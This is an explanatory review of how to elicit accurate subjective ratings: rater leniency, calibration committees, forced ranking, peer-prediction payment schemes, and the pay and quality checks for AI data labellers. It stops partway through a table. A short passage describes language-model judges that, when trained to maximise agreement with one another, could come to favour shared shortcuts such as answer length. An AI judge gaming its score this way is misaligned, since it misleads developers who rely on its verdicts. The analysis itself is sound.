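They did test what the ratings would be worth to an employer. In their hypothetical firm, a worker who stays in his present job produces output equal to his performance. A promoted worker produces twice his performance minus the average performance of all workers, so promotion raises output only for workers who are better than average. The model predicts that using the ratings to choose whom to promote adds an average of about 0.4 × σ × √*R*² to output per worker. With σ² = 240, that is 4.4 points when *R*² is 0.50 and 3.2 when it is 0.27.

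In the experiment, ratings from the first treatment would have raised average output from 42.5 to about 45.8. Linking pay to the ratings reduced that gain by 1.3 points, or 40%, but the reduction is significant only at the 10% level. The benefit of accuracy pay is better established: it raised output by 1.2 points when the worker had a bonus (p = 0.028).

These figures come from the 2023 version of the paper. The version Kusterer and Sliwka (2025) published in *Management Science* has the same conclusions.

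The experimenters could pay for accuracy because they knew each worker's score on all ten pages. If work has no verifiable outcome, nobody can pay a rater according to her error, or measure *R*² to find out how much information the ratings carry. Comparing raters with one another is a possible substitute, but it has its own problems. The experiment also gave supervisors a narrow task, estimating a percentage from a sample. Kusterer and Sliwka expect personal bias to have more effect when supervisors have more freedom.

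### Why more generous raters did better

The model predicts that a rater who cares more about workers will be more lenient, especially when the rating affects the workers' pay. To test this, Kusterer and Sliwka had each supervisor make six choices about dividing money between herself and a worker she had not rated. They considered a supervisor more prosocial the more she gave up for the worker.

When there was no bonus or accuracy pay, a supervisor who was one standard deviation more prosocial than average gave ratings 5.6 points higher. With the bonus, this gap should have widened but instead shrank to about 2 points, though the change could be due to chance. Without accuracy pay, a higher rating cost the supervisor nothing, so even someone who cared only slightly about the worker may have been willing to give one.

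More prosocial supervisors also gave more informative ratings. A supervisor one standard deviation more prosocial than average spent about 13 seconds longer on the rating, which typically took around 90 seconds, and wrote a longer explanation. Her average squared error was 65 lower, and the hypothetical employer earned about half a point more per worker from her ratings. Both differences are significant at the 5% level.

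The model does not predict this because it treats λ as a fixed property of the pages. In practice, λ also depends on how carefully the rater reads them. Concern for workers can therefore make raters more lenient while also raising λ, and in this experiment the benefit of more careful reading outweighed any harm from leniency. Some supervisors seem not to have made the effort to use the scores well, even with the scores in front of them.

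This evidence is exploratory. The experiment did not manipulate prosociality, so some other trait, such as conscientiousness, might explain both the generosity and the care. When Kusterer and Sliwka controlled for the length of the explanation and the time spent, the link between prosociality and accuracy weakened but did not disappear.

Caring about workers in general is also different from being fond of one of them. Such fondness may explain the inflated ratings that Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) found in small call-centre teams in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*. Prendergast and Topel assumed that close ties to particular workers make ratings worse. Kusterer and Sliwka suspect the same, but their experiment could not test it because all the participants were anonymous. If they are right, the best rater would be a considerate person who doesn't know the workers.

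### Raters who worry about marking someone too low

A rater may be lenient even if she wants every rating to be right. Golman and Bhatia assume that she feels worse about rating a worker too low than too high, perhaps out of sympathy or because she fears discouraging him. She would report his performance accurately if she knew it exactly, but because she is unsure, she adds a few points to her estimate to avoid rating him too low.

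In their example, a manager called Alice considers under-rating someone by a point six times as bad as over-rating him by a point. She therefore raises each rating until it is six times as likely to be too high as too low, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that it is too low. Her employees' competence has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, and her observations of it have an error with a standard deviation of 6, so λ is 64/100, or 0.64.

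| | What Alice sees | Her best estimate | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | 60 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| Bob | 40 | 43.6 | 48.7 |

Alice adds 5.1 points to both of her best estimates. The ratings are lenient and compressed, but an employer who knows how much she adds can subtract it and recover the estimates exactly.

This no longer works if Alice knows some employees better than others. Suppose she sees little of a third employee, so that the error in her impression of him has a standard deviation of 12. Because she is less sure of her estimate, she adds 7.1 points instead of 5.1. If she believes two employees are equally good, she then gives the higher rating to the one whose work she has seen less of. An employer who doesn't know how closely she watched each of them will misread the ratings.

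Golman and Bhatia's theory implies that better information should make raters less lenient. In Kusterer and Sliwka's formula, leniency depends only on the rater's motives, so better information should not change it. In their experiment, supervisors who saw four pages gave ratings about 1.2 points lower than those who saw one, a difference that could be due to chance. Kusterer and Sliwka take this as a lack of support for Golman and Bhatia, but the test is weak. If the worry about under-rating caused all the leniency in the treatments with a bonus, seeing four pages should have lowered ratings by two or three points, and the margin of error includes a drop of that size.

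Golman and Bhatia also study how the employer adjusts pay when it knows that the manager is lenient. The employer lowers the basic wage to offset the expected generosity, so the employee is no better off. It also makes pay depend less on the rating, to get more accurate ratings for training and hiring, and employees then work less hard. This weakening of incentives depends on an assumption that the employer loses money whenever a rating differs from true competence, even if it can predict the difference. An employer that subtracted Alice's 5.1 points would have less reason to weaken incentives.

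They recommend clearer criteria and better measures of performance, which should reduce both leniency and compression. But better information may not be enough. *How Control System Design Affects Performance Evaluation Compression* (2016) reports an experiment in which more accurate information led managers to distinguish more between strong and weak employees, but only when evaluation outcomes were transparent.

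### Relying less on a rating to learn more from it

If tying pay to a rating distorts it, a firm may want to give the rating less weight than its accuracy seems to justify. In Prendergast and Topel's model, when workers don't mind risk and the penalty for inaccuracy is fixed, the supervisor's rating should have no effect on pay. The firm sets pay from its own information, even if that information is less accurate, and uses the rating only to decide which job suits the worker.

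One American economics department reportedly gives tenure to anyone who has published six articles in refereed journals, at least one of them in a top-five journal. It gives little weight to senior colleagues' opinions of the research, even though those opinions are useful. The department reportedly adopted this rule in response to earlier favouritism.

A firm could instead ask the supervisor for two ratings, one for pay and one for placement. Prendergast and Topel doubt this would work for long. Placement usually affects a worker's prospects too, and a firm that holds a candid rating will be tempted to use it when setting pay. Employers' private ratings of freelancers likewise began to rise once the online labour market published their averages.

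The rated person can also corrupt a measure. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) built on Prendergast and Topel to study people who try to look good. Suppose a firm wants to give its most important tasks to its most talented employees, and it judges talent by the results of an earlier project. Those results reflect talent, but also how much each employee polished them to impress the firm. Employees polish more when more depends on the results, and some are better at it than others.

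If the firm puts weight *w* on the results, the results equal talent plus *w* times the employee's knack. Suppose talent and knack are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Then *R*² is 1/(1 + *w*²), which is the earlier formula with λ and σ² equal to 1 and *B* equal to *w*². The last column of the table gives the average squared gap between an employee's talent and the importance of the task he gets.

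| Weight on the results | *R*² | Average squared error in assigning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If the firm puts no weight on the results, they reveal talent perfectly, but the firm makes no use of them. If it notices this and starts to trust them completely, with a weight of 1, it provokes so much polishing that it does no better than if it had ignored them. If it keeps adjusting the weight to fit its latest data, it can settle at 0.68, where the weight is right for the amount of polishing it causes. It does better still at 0.59, because the gain from better results is larger than the loss from using them too little.

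The firm will find it hard to stay at 0.59. Employees polish less at that weight, so once the results are in, the firm would prefer the weight of 0.74 that the data then support. If employees expect it to switch, they will polish more. The firm therefore has to make a promise it will later want to break, like an editor who has promised a bonus. Competition makes the promise harder to keep, because a bank that underuses credit data will lose business to other banks. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) gives the example of borrowers who spread their spending over several credit cards, which improves their credit scores without making them more likely to repay.

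In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik show that higher stakes can make a measure reveal more about people's skill at raising their scores and less about what they would have done naturally. Letting more people see a measure can therefore make it less useful to those who already relied on it, because a wider audience raises the stakes. For example, a firm that publishes its internal ratings to help other employers might learn less from them itself if employees then work harder on appearances.

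*Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test, some as a low-stakes check on their schools and others for admission to the country's top universities. Higher stakes widened the gap in scores between rich and poor students, which suggests that wealthier students prepared more for the test. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at university.

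Frankel and Kartik assume that the firm has no use for the skill of raising one's score. They note that the ability to study for a test may also help in later courses, and that their conclusion can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about that ability. Higher stakes may then make the measure more informative, even if they also favour people who can afford to prepare.

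## Checking ratings against other ratings

An experimenter who knows every worker's true score can pay raters for accuracy, but an editor who will never learn how good an essay was can only compare readers' opinions. Firms make this kind of comparison when they average several ratings or ask a committee to review them. Under peer prediction, a rater's pay also depends on the comparison.

### Several raters for one worker

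*Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2024) tested whether three raters judge better than one, with 200 participants in Cologne. In each round, an employee spent four minutes counting the sevens in blocks of digits. His supervisor saw only the number of blocks he got right plus a random error with a standard deviation of three blocks, and she earned more the closer her rating was to his true performance.

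Some employees had one supervisor who saw one such figure. Others had three supervisors who each saw a different figure, discussed the figures for 150 seconds in an online chat, and earned nothing unless they all gave the same rating. A third group had one supervisor who saw three figures.

Over the last five rounds, when the rating also set the employee's pay, a supervisor with one figure was off by an average of 2.37 blocks. Three supervisors together were off by 1.75, and one supervisor with three figures by 1.52. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so the improvement seems to come from the extra information rather than the discussion.

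If performance has a variance of σ² and the error in each figure has a variance of ν², a rater with *M* figures should give their average a weight of

*M*σ²/(*M*σ² + ν²)

and give the rest of the weight to what she expected beforehand. In the experiment, this comes to 0.53 for one figure and 0.77 for three. Supervisors with one figure gave it a weight of 0.47, groups of three gave the average 0.65, and single supervisors with three figures gave it 0.71. Ratings that follow the work more closely also reward effort more. Employees solved about 1.2 more blocks per round when their supervisor had three figures instead of one. With three supervisors, the gain was 0.6 blocks and not significant, although it grew to 1.1 in the last two rounds, as employees learned that the ratings were more accurate.

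The supervisors' errors were independent and nobody had a favourite, but raters at work often like the same people. In the earlier example, one rater's scores have an *R*² of 0.27 because her leniency varies from worker to worker. If three raters' leniency varies independently, their average has an *R*² of 0.53. If all three are lenient towards the same workers by the same amount, the *R*² is only 0.33, and adding more raters could not raise it above 0.38.

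### Committees and quotas

In a 2011 survey of large American companies that Ockenfels and colleagues cite, 54% of those with formal appraisals had a group, often called a calibration committee, that reviewed supervisors' ratings. Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019) studied such committees in a large multinational in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*. According to Strategic Finance's *Employee appraisals and the calibration process*, the committee members were generally managers one level above the supervisors. They agreed on what each grade meant, then went through the ratings of similar employees who shared a bonus pool.

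The committees changed a quarter of the ratings, and they lowered ratings more often and by more than they raised them. They tended to lower ratings given by supervisors who had rated above the average. They were less likely to change the rating of an employee far below them in the hierarchy, whose supervisor knew much more about his work than they did. Ratings became less lenient and more consistent across supervisors, but they also fell within a narrower range.

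If the committees only corrected for some supervisors rating more generously than others, the ratings became more informative despite the compression. But if one supervisor's team really was better, pulling her ratings towards the average removed information about performance. When nobody knows true performance, nobody can tell from the ratings' consistency which of these happened.

A committee can also judge the supervisors. In *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020) used several years of data from a professional service firm to examine whether its committee considered how supervisors had rated their staff when it decided the supervisors' own ratings and promotions. They distinguished supervisors who rated badly for lack of skill from those who did so opportunistically. According to Ockenfels and colleagues' summary, such committees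 tend to discipline supervisors who provide biased information. This gives supervisors a reason to avoid careless or biased ratings, but they may also learn to report whatever the committee expects.

Some supervisors may inflate their ratings because a committee will review them. An online experiment, *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, found signs of more leniency among supervisors who expected their peers to review their ratings. A supervisor who expects the committee to lower a rating may raise it beforehand to compensate. Committees can also add their own biases. Ockenfels and colleagues cite a 2021 laboratory study by Mengel in which open discussion introduced a gender bias into a committee's assessments.

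A firm can instead limit leniency with a forced ranking, which sets a quota for each grade. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers were 6% to 12% more productive when supervisors had to give differentiated grades than when they could rate freely. The gain was less clear among people who had already worked under free ratings, and the quotas did harm when workers could sabotage one another. Pull and Glökler (2020) also warn, based on a field study, that quotas may make employees less cooperative. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that compared quotas with ratings that supervisors chose freely, so the 6% to 12% estimate should be treated with caution. A quota also guarantees only the number of top grades, so the wrong people may still get them.

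### Paying for agreement

The simplest way to pay a rater without knowing the truth is to reward her for agreeing with someone else. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish built a game on this principle to get people to label images. Two players saw the same picture and scored if their descriptions matched. To prevent collusion, the game banned certain words and paired players at random for each image. But Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species.

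When most work is poor, paying raters to agree with each other can lead them to misreport their opinions. Suppose one essay in ten is good, and each reader judges an essay correctly 80% of the time. Readers mistakenly like many of the poor essays, so an essay that one reader likes has only a 31% chance of being good and a 38% chance of being liked by another reader. If the editor pays for agreement, a reader who likes an essay will therefore call it poor.

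Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's peer prediction (2005) solves this by treating her verdict as a forecast of the other reader's. "Good" counts as forecasting a 38% chance that he will like the essay, and "poor" as forecasting a 22% chance. The editor might pay her £1 minus the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if he likes the essay and 0 if he doesn't. If she likes the essay, she can expect 76.3p for saying so and 73.5p for calling it poor. She expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, as long as the other reader does too.

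However, reading the essay adds very little to what a reader earns. If the other reader is honest, a reader who always answers "poor" without opening the essay earns an average of 80.6p, and a careful reader earns 81.3p. To cover 50p worth of reading time, the editor would have to multiply the payments by nearly 70. She also has to know how common good essays are and how readers interpret their own impressions, which Lehmann thinks is unlikely in most real uses.

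If both readers always answer "poor", each earns 95p, compared with 81p for honesty. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) that tested this danger with paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of many rounds, players saw a private signal and chose what to report, knowing what each combination of reports would pay. They soon settled on false reports that paid more, while a comparison group on flat pay reported more honestly. The design made coordination easy. Reporting a signal also took no effort, so flat pay might do worse when an honest answer takes an hour of reading.

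### Asking for a prediction as well

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the editor to know how common good essays are. Each reader gives her own verdict and predicts what share of the others will say "good". She earns more the closer her prediction is to the actual share, and more if her verdict is more common than the readers predicted.

Suppose a large group of readers judges an essay from the same example. If the essay is good, about 80% like it, but on average the group predicts that only 35% will, because even those who like it expect to be in a minority. If the essay is poor, 20% like it and the average prediction is 25%. "Good" is therefore more common than predicted only when the essay is good, so a reader who likes it has a reason to say so even if she expects most others to disagree.

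The original method needs many respondents, though later versions work with two or three. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common good work is, but Lehmann notes that surveys often contradict this. As with peer prediction, respondents who coordinate on false answers can earn at least as much as honest ones.

Most experiments with the method told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the formula. That claim is true only if everyone else is honest and the assumptions hold. Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well, whatever the formula behind it. For example, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People who had to hand over the money gave 44%. When the question was hypothetical, people claimed they would give 77%, or 47% if they were assured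 that honesty would earn the most. The assurance had a weaker effect in Barrage and Lee (2010), where people voted on a donation. It reduced support in a hypothetical vote from 81% to 66%, but only 40% voted for the donation when it was real.

Weaver and Prelec also ran an experiment without the assurance, in which people only saw their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, so they may have learned from this feedback that honest answers scored higher. If firms use the assurance widely, employees may find out that it isn't quite true and stop believing it.

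### Using many items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) made honesty pay at least as well as collusion on a single answer, by having each rater judge several items. Suppose half of a large batch of essays are good, and two readers each judge an essay correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so on essays that both have read they agree

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

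of the time. If the editor compares one reader's verdict on one essay with the other's verdict on a different essay, they agree 50% of the time, by chance. She pays for the difference, 0.18 per shared essay.

| What the readers do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One reads carefully, the other guesses half the time | 59% | 50% | 0.09 |
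| One reads carefully, the other always says "good" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If careful reading costs a reader 9p per essay, the editor needs to pay her at least 50p per point of score. The score for readers who are right with probabilities *a* and *b* is 2(*a* − ½)(*b* − ½), so one reader's reward for care depends on the other's accuracy. A careful reader whose partner is right only 60% of the time scores 0.06 instead of 0.18. At 50p a point she would earn only 3p per essay, so she would stop reading carefully.

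The score is also noisy. With 20 shared essays, chance typically moves it by about 0.10 in either direction, so a careful reader will sometimes earn less than a lazy one. The method handles only questions with two possible answers, but Shnayder and colleagues (2016) extended it to questions with more.

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) offers some evidence that pay based on other people's answers can motivate effort. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could do unpaid tasks to draw marbles from that box as clues. Those who bet on the truth did the most tasks, followed by those who bet on other participants' answers, and then those on flat pay. The experimenters explained the payments in full without hinting that honesty was best. But a separate study of a very similar method, which Lehmann also cites, found no improvement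 in honesty over flat pay.

### Shared shortcuts and shared mistakes

Subtracting chance agreement means readers gain nothing by always saying "good", but they can still gain from a rule whose answer depends on the essay. Suppose both readers, without reading the essays, call an essay good if it is longer than average. They agree on every shared essay and on half of the others, so they score 0.50, nearly three times as much as careful readers.

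A reader who goes by length while the other reads carefully scores only 0.06 if length matches quality 60% of the time. Honesty is therefore still the best response when the other reader is honest, but two readers who each expect the other to go by length have no reason to stop doing so. Tired readers could each start using the shortcut without conspiring. Pairing readers at random makes explicit deals harder but doesn't prevent readers from using the same obvious cue.

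A more reliable remedy is to compare readers with someone the editor trusts. If the trusted reader is right 90% of the time, a careful reader scores 0.24 against him and a reader who judges by length scores 0.08, whatever the other readers do. The trusted reader could read just one essay in ten, chosen at random after the others have reported, if the editor pays ten times as much for each comparison.

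Karger and colleagues (2021) tested something similar with 1,284 people who made forecasts. They told one group it would earn the most by matching the forecasts of people with a strong record. This group was significantly more accurate than people on flat pay and almost as accurate as people whose pay depended on the real outcome. Lehmann cautions that the result may not carry over to groups of equal skill who predict each other's answers, because the participants had good reason to think the forecasts they were trying to match were close to the truth.

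A mistake that all readers share is harder to deal with. Suppose a confident style impresses every reader, so that they all form the same opinion of each essay, and that opinion is right 80% of the time. They score 0.50, while readers who are equally accurate but make independent mistakes score 0.18. A reader who is not swayed by the style and is always right agrees with the others on only 80% of essays and scores 0.30, so she would earn more by making the same mistakes as they do.

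A formula that uses only the verdicts cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a shared insight, because readers may report the same thing in either case. Some methods do reward uncommon knowledge. The square-root agreement rule gives a larger reward for a match on an unusual answer, so a player may benefit from typing "Iberian lynx", but only if some other players know the species.

Another method, choice-matching, pairs the unverifiable question with one whose answer will become known. For example, a forecaster might predict how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 and whether a company will reach a particular fusion milestone by 2030. Her pay depends partly on how accurately people who gave the same answer about 2100 predict the milestone, so she wants to give the same answer as people who share her views.

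This works only if people expect the two answers to be positively related. In a Warsaw survey, Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) paired willingness to pay for solar panels with willingness to donate to reforestation. Only 54% of participants expected a positive relationship, and 25% thought that people who would pay more for one would pay less for the other. Even where the answers are related, a group's accuracy about 2030 may not extend to 2100.

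Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The evidence is sparse, and most of the formulas are so complicated that the people they are supposed to motivate can't understand them.

### Colleagues who rate each other

Peer prediction usually assumes that raters care only about their payment. Colleagues often care a great deal about what happens to each other, and they may also know more about one another's work than any manager does.

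Deb, Li and Mukherjee's *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations* models a firm with two workers. Everyone sees how well the team does, but only a worker's colleague gets an impression of his effort, which the colleague reports privately to the firm. The firm commits to a fixed wage fund and gives any money it withholds from the workers to an outsider.

Deb and colleagues found that in a single period, the best contract cuts a worker's pay only if the team's result is the worst possible and his colleague also gives him the worst report. Suppose effort costs each worker £3. The worst result has a 20% chance if both try and a 50% chance if one shirks. A worker who tries has a 10% chance of the worst report, and one who shirks has a 40% chance. The deduction that makes effort worthwhile is

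£3/(0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1) = £16.67.

A worker who tries loses this sum only 2% of the time, so the two workers together lose an average of 67p to the outsider, compared with £2 if pay depended on the report alone. But each worker's share of the wage fund is only £3.33, so a worker who lost the sum would owe the firm £13.33, which few employers could collect.

Under this contract, a worker's report never affects his own pay, so a worker who shirks can't protect himself by praising his colleague. He could do so if the contract penalised the workers only when both reports were bad, although that rule would rarely penalise two people who were trying. But because his pay doesn't depend on his report, he also has no reason to take care over it.

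In a continuing relationship, a patient firm doesn't need to base pay on peer reports, because it can keep its promise of a bonus for good team results without giving any money away. An impatient firm can use the reports to reduce the bonus it has to promise, as long as using them doesn't waste too much money. Deb and colleagues also describe a case that resembles peer prediction. If two workers' impressions match when both try but are unrelated when one shirks, the firm can detect shirking from a mismatch and reward the workers for agreeing.

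The workers in this model have nothing to gain from each other's failure. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (Huang, Shum and colleagues, 2019) studies a Chinese professional service firm where employees could gain from it. Everyone in a department rated everyone else anonymously from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to rank in the top half of colleagues at the same level and meet objective requirements such as attendance, academic qualifications and experience. The data cover 153 employees and 7,778 ratings from 2010 to 2014.

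The table shows how the average rating depended on whether the rater had the same rank as the person rated and whether the person rated had met the objective requirements. Each figure is the difference from the top-left case, estimated with a regression that controls for lasting differences between the people rated.

| Person rated | Rater of a different rank | Rater of the same rank |
|---|---|---|
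| Had not met the requirements | 0 | +0.44 |
| Had met the requirements | +0.17 | +0.11 |

Colleagues of a different rank rated people who had met the requirements higher than people who had not, but rivals of the same rank rated them 0.33 points lower. Huang and colleagues think employees strategically hold back their strongest competitors, and perhaps disguise this by rating the rest generously.

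Employees rated a qualified rival only 0.06 points lower than other colleagues did, but rated an unqualified one 0.44 points higher. Sympathy for colleagues who had fallen behind could explain part of the higher ratings. Still, department heads' ratings correlated at 0.83 with those from other ranks and only 0.52 with those from the same rank, which suggests that rivals were judging something other than performance.

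Huang and colleagues then estimated each employee's chance of promotion without the same-rank ratings. The average chance changed by only 0.03 percentage points, but this is not very informative because the firm ranks employees against one another, so gains for some largely offset losses for others. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, and nearly half of employees saw no change. The effect was limited because ratings from other ranks made up most of the overall average rating.

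Anonymity protects raters from retaliation, but it also makes it safer to mark down a rival. Changing how much colleagues gain from each other's success may help more than anonymity. Ockenfels and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Carpenter and co-authors in which workers rated their peers. The ratings led to sabotage when workers competed for a prize, and they improved performance more when workers shared the profits than when they earned fixed wages.

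### When the raters are language models

A developer could use the same agreement score to compare language models that judge answers. These models can rate thousands of answers cheaply, and with 10,000 shared answers, chance would typically move the score by only about 0.005.

Shared mistakes are a greater danger with AI judges than with human readers. Two copies of the same model that always give the same verdict would get an agreement score of 0.50 on evenly split answers, whether they were right 95% of the time or 55%. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. If the developer then trains a judge to raise its agreement score, the judge could come to rely more on any cue that the other judge also follows, such as the length of an answer. Comparing the judges' verdicts with those of careful people on a random sample would help expose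 such a cue, as long as those people had read the answers and did not favour long ones themselves.

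## How contractors rate and pay data labellers

Whether the people who check an AI judge read the answers carefully depends on how they are hired, rated and paid. AI companies leave much of this to contractors. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies that collect and label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 such companies.

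Some contractors are outsourcing firms with their own employees. Sama employed more than 1,000 people in Nairobi on work for Meta until April 2026. Others are online platforms. Outlier, for example, which is owned by the data company Scale AI, pays independent workers by the task. Contractors may also use subcontractors. GlobalLogic hires some of its workers for Google projects directly and others through at least seven subcontractors, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*.

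For that report, a union of Alphabet workers and a campaigning organisation surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with grievances are probably over-represented. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week.

Specialists can earn more. Mercor recruits professionals such as lawyers and bankers, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Mercor's chief executive has put the average rate at $95 an hour, but workers told Business Insider of a $16 rate. Rates also differ widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job-listing site AITraining.jobs compiled from advertised rates, found that the best-paying platform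 typically offered American residents more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

Specialists are in demand because a computer cannot test a financial analysis or an advertisement the way it tests code. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language account of work at Mercor, describes how AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for a good answer, which can then serve as the test. A worker given the name Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told her which company the work was for. Mercor suspended the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

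### What a score decides

A reviewer's score can decide whether a labeller gets paid for a task, gets more tasks or can stay on the platform. On Outlier, workers review each other. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe), an essay about a friend who worked there, describes mathematicians who set problems for an AI model and correct the first wrong step in its reasoning. Other mathematicians on the platform must approve every problem and its answer. The advertised rate is $50 an hour, but half the tasks are reviews, which pay $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equally long, the average would be $37.50 an hour. Workers also earn nothing for a problem the model solves quickly, because it is too easy to be useful.

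Elsewhere, contractors score workers with test items and automated measures of speed and accuracy. One Telus worker in the survey described weekly quality-control tasks. A GlobalLogic worker said the firm expected 97% accuracy but gave instructions that didn't cover many of the answers she had to rate. Workers who miss a target may be suspended until they pass another test. Among respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made it completely clear what standards they had to meet to stay in good standing.

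Contractors have a reason to be vague about why a worker failed, since a cheat who knows which measure caught him can avoid it next time. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms say they withhold the reasons for suspensions to keep out scammers. But honest workers also need those reasons to improve.

Speed is much easier to measure than care, and paying for what is easy to measure can misdirect workers' effort, as it did at Sears. In the survey, 69% of respondents had an expected time for each task, and more than half of them thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

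Appeals seem unreliable. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer who lacked it had marked down her answer. She could appeal, but managers often told people to raise their average by doing more tasks instead. Another worker said he was suspended for three months, received what looked like an automated reply, and was reinstated only after a manager he knew intervened. These are the workers' own accounts, and they don't show how often appeals fail.

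### Two ways to check a preference

Choosing the better of two answers is often a matter of taste, so reviewers can't check it as they would a step in a proof. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asks about the history of the bed. Both answers trace it from simple platforms through medieval canopied beds to adjustable beds. Careful readers could prefer either answer, so a labeller's choice alone is almost no evidence of whether they read them.

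In the model of Liu and colleagues, introduced earlier, a labeller judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. When he is careful, he chooses as a person drawn at random from the population would. The contractor wants to estimate η from a sample of the labeller's work.

It could ask an expert to judge the same pairs and count how often the two agree. If *p* is the share of people who prefer the first answer and *p*ₑ is the chance that the expert does, the agreement rate is

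½ + 2η(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½).

Suppose *p* and *p*ₑ are both 70%. A careful labeller and the expert then both choose the first answer 49% of the time and both choose the second 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of such pairs. Someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert on 50%. Going from no care to full care therefore raises agreement by only eight percentage points.

The alternative is to show the labeller some pairs twice and count how often he makes the same choice. A careful person sometimes changes his mind, so let δ be the share of carefully judged pairs on which his second choice is unrelated to his first. Half of those will match by chance. The agreement rate is then

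½ + ½η(1 − δ).

The table compares the two checks, with δ at 10%.

| Share of pairs judged with care (η) | Agrees with the expert | Agrees with himself |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 56.4% | 86% |
| 100% | 58% | 95% |

To tell a fully careful labeller from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each case, the contractor would need about 110 repeated pairs or about 10,000 pairs judged by an expert.

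Comparing labellers with an expert works badly when their tastes differ. If 70% of people similar to the labellers prefer the first of two answers, but the expert has only a 40% chance of preferring it, a careful labeller will agree with her 46% of the time, less than the 50% he would get by flipping a coin. The second check avoids this problem because it compares the labeller only with himself, so an unusual but stable taste doesn't lower his score.

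Real datasets also contain easy pairs, which makes the expert's task less difficult. Liu and colleagues calculated the smallest possible error for four public datasets, generously assuming that the checker knows exactly what share of people would choose each answer. In three of them, the checker still needed between 100 and 500 pairs to reach a reasonably reliable verdict. The fourth needed far fewer, because most of its pairs had a clear winner. A labeller might judge 1,000 pairs a week, so a firm that could afford to have experts check several hundred of them could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

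Checking whether a labeller makes the same choice when shown the same pair of answers twice has weaknesses that are missing from the model. In the model, careless labellers choose at random, but someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent without reading either one. A labeller who always picks the first answer would also pass, unless the contractor swaps the order the second time. A labeller may also recognise the pair, or misunderstand the instructions in the same way both times.

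The formula also holds only if someone who reads a pair carefully once will do so again. If a labeller is careful 80% of the time, and his care on one reading is independent of his care on the other, he reads both copies carefully only 64% of the time. He then agrees with himself on 79% of pairs instead of 86%, and a contractor using the formula would underestimate his care. The study supports the self-consistency check with calculations and simulations using existing datasets, but did not try it on working labellers.

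### Questions with a known answer

A contractor can also mix in "golden questions", whose answers it already knows. In the first formula, this means choosing pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. If 99% of people prefer one answer, a careful labeller agrees with a careful expert 98% of the time, so the contractor learns about as much from each golden question as from a repeated pair.

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that golden questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to pick the pairs it is most certain about, and people can then screen these candidates. On most of the six datasets tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded choices over 90% of the time for the most certain tenth of pairs.

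They tested the idea with 90 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking golden questions, while for the other 45 the same two questions included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1". The table shows average accuracy on the other seven pairs.

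| Type of check | People who passed both | People who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
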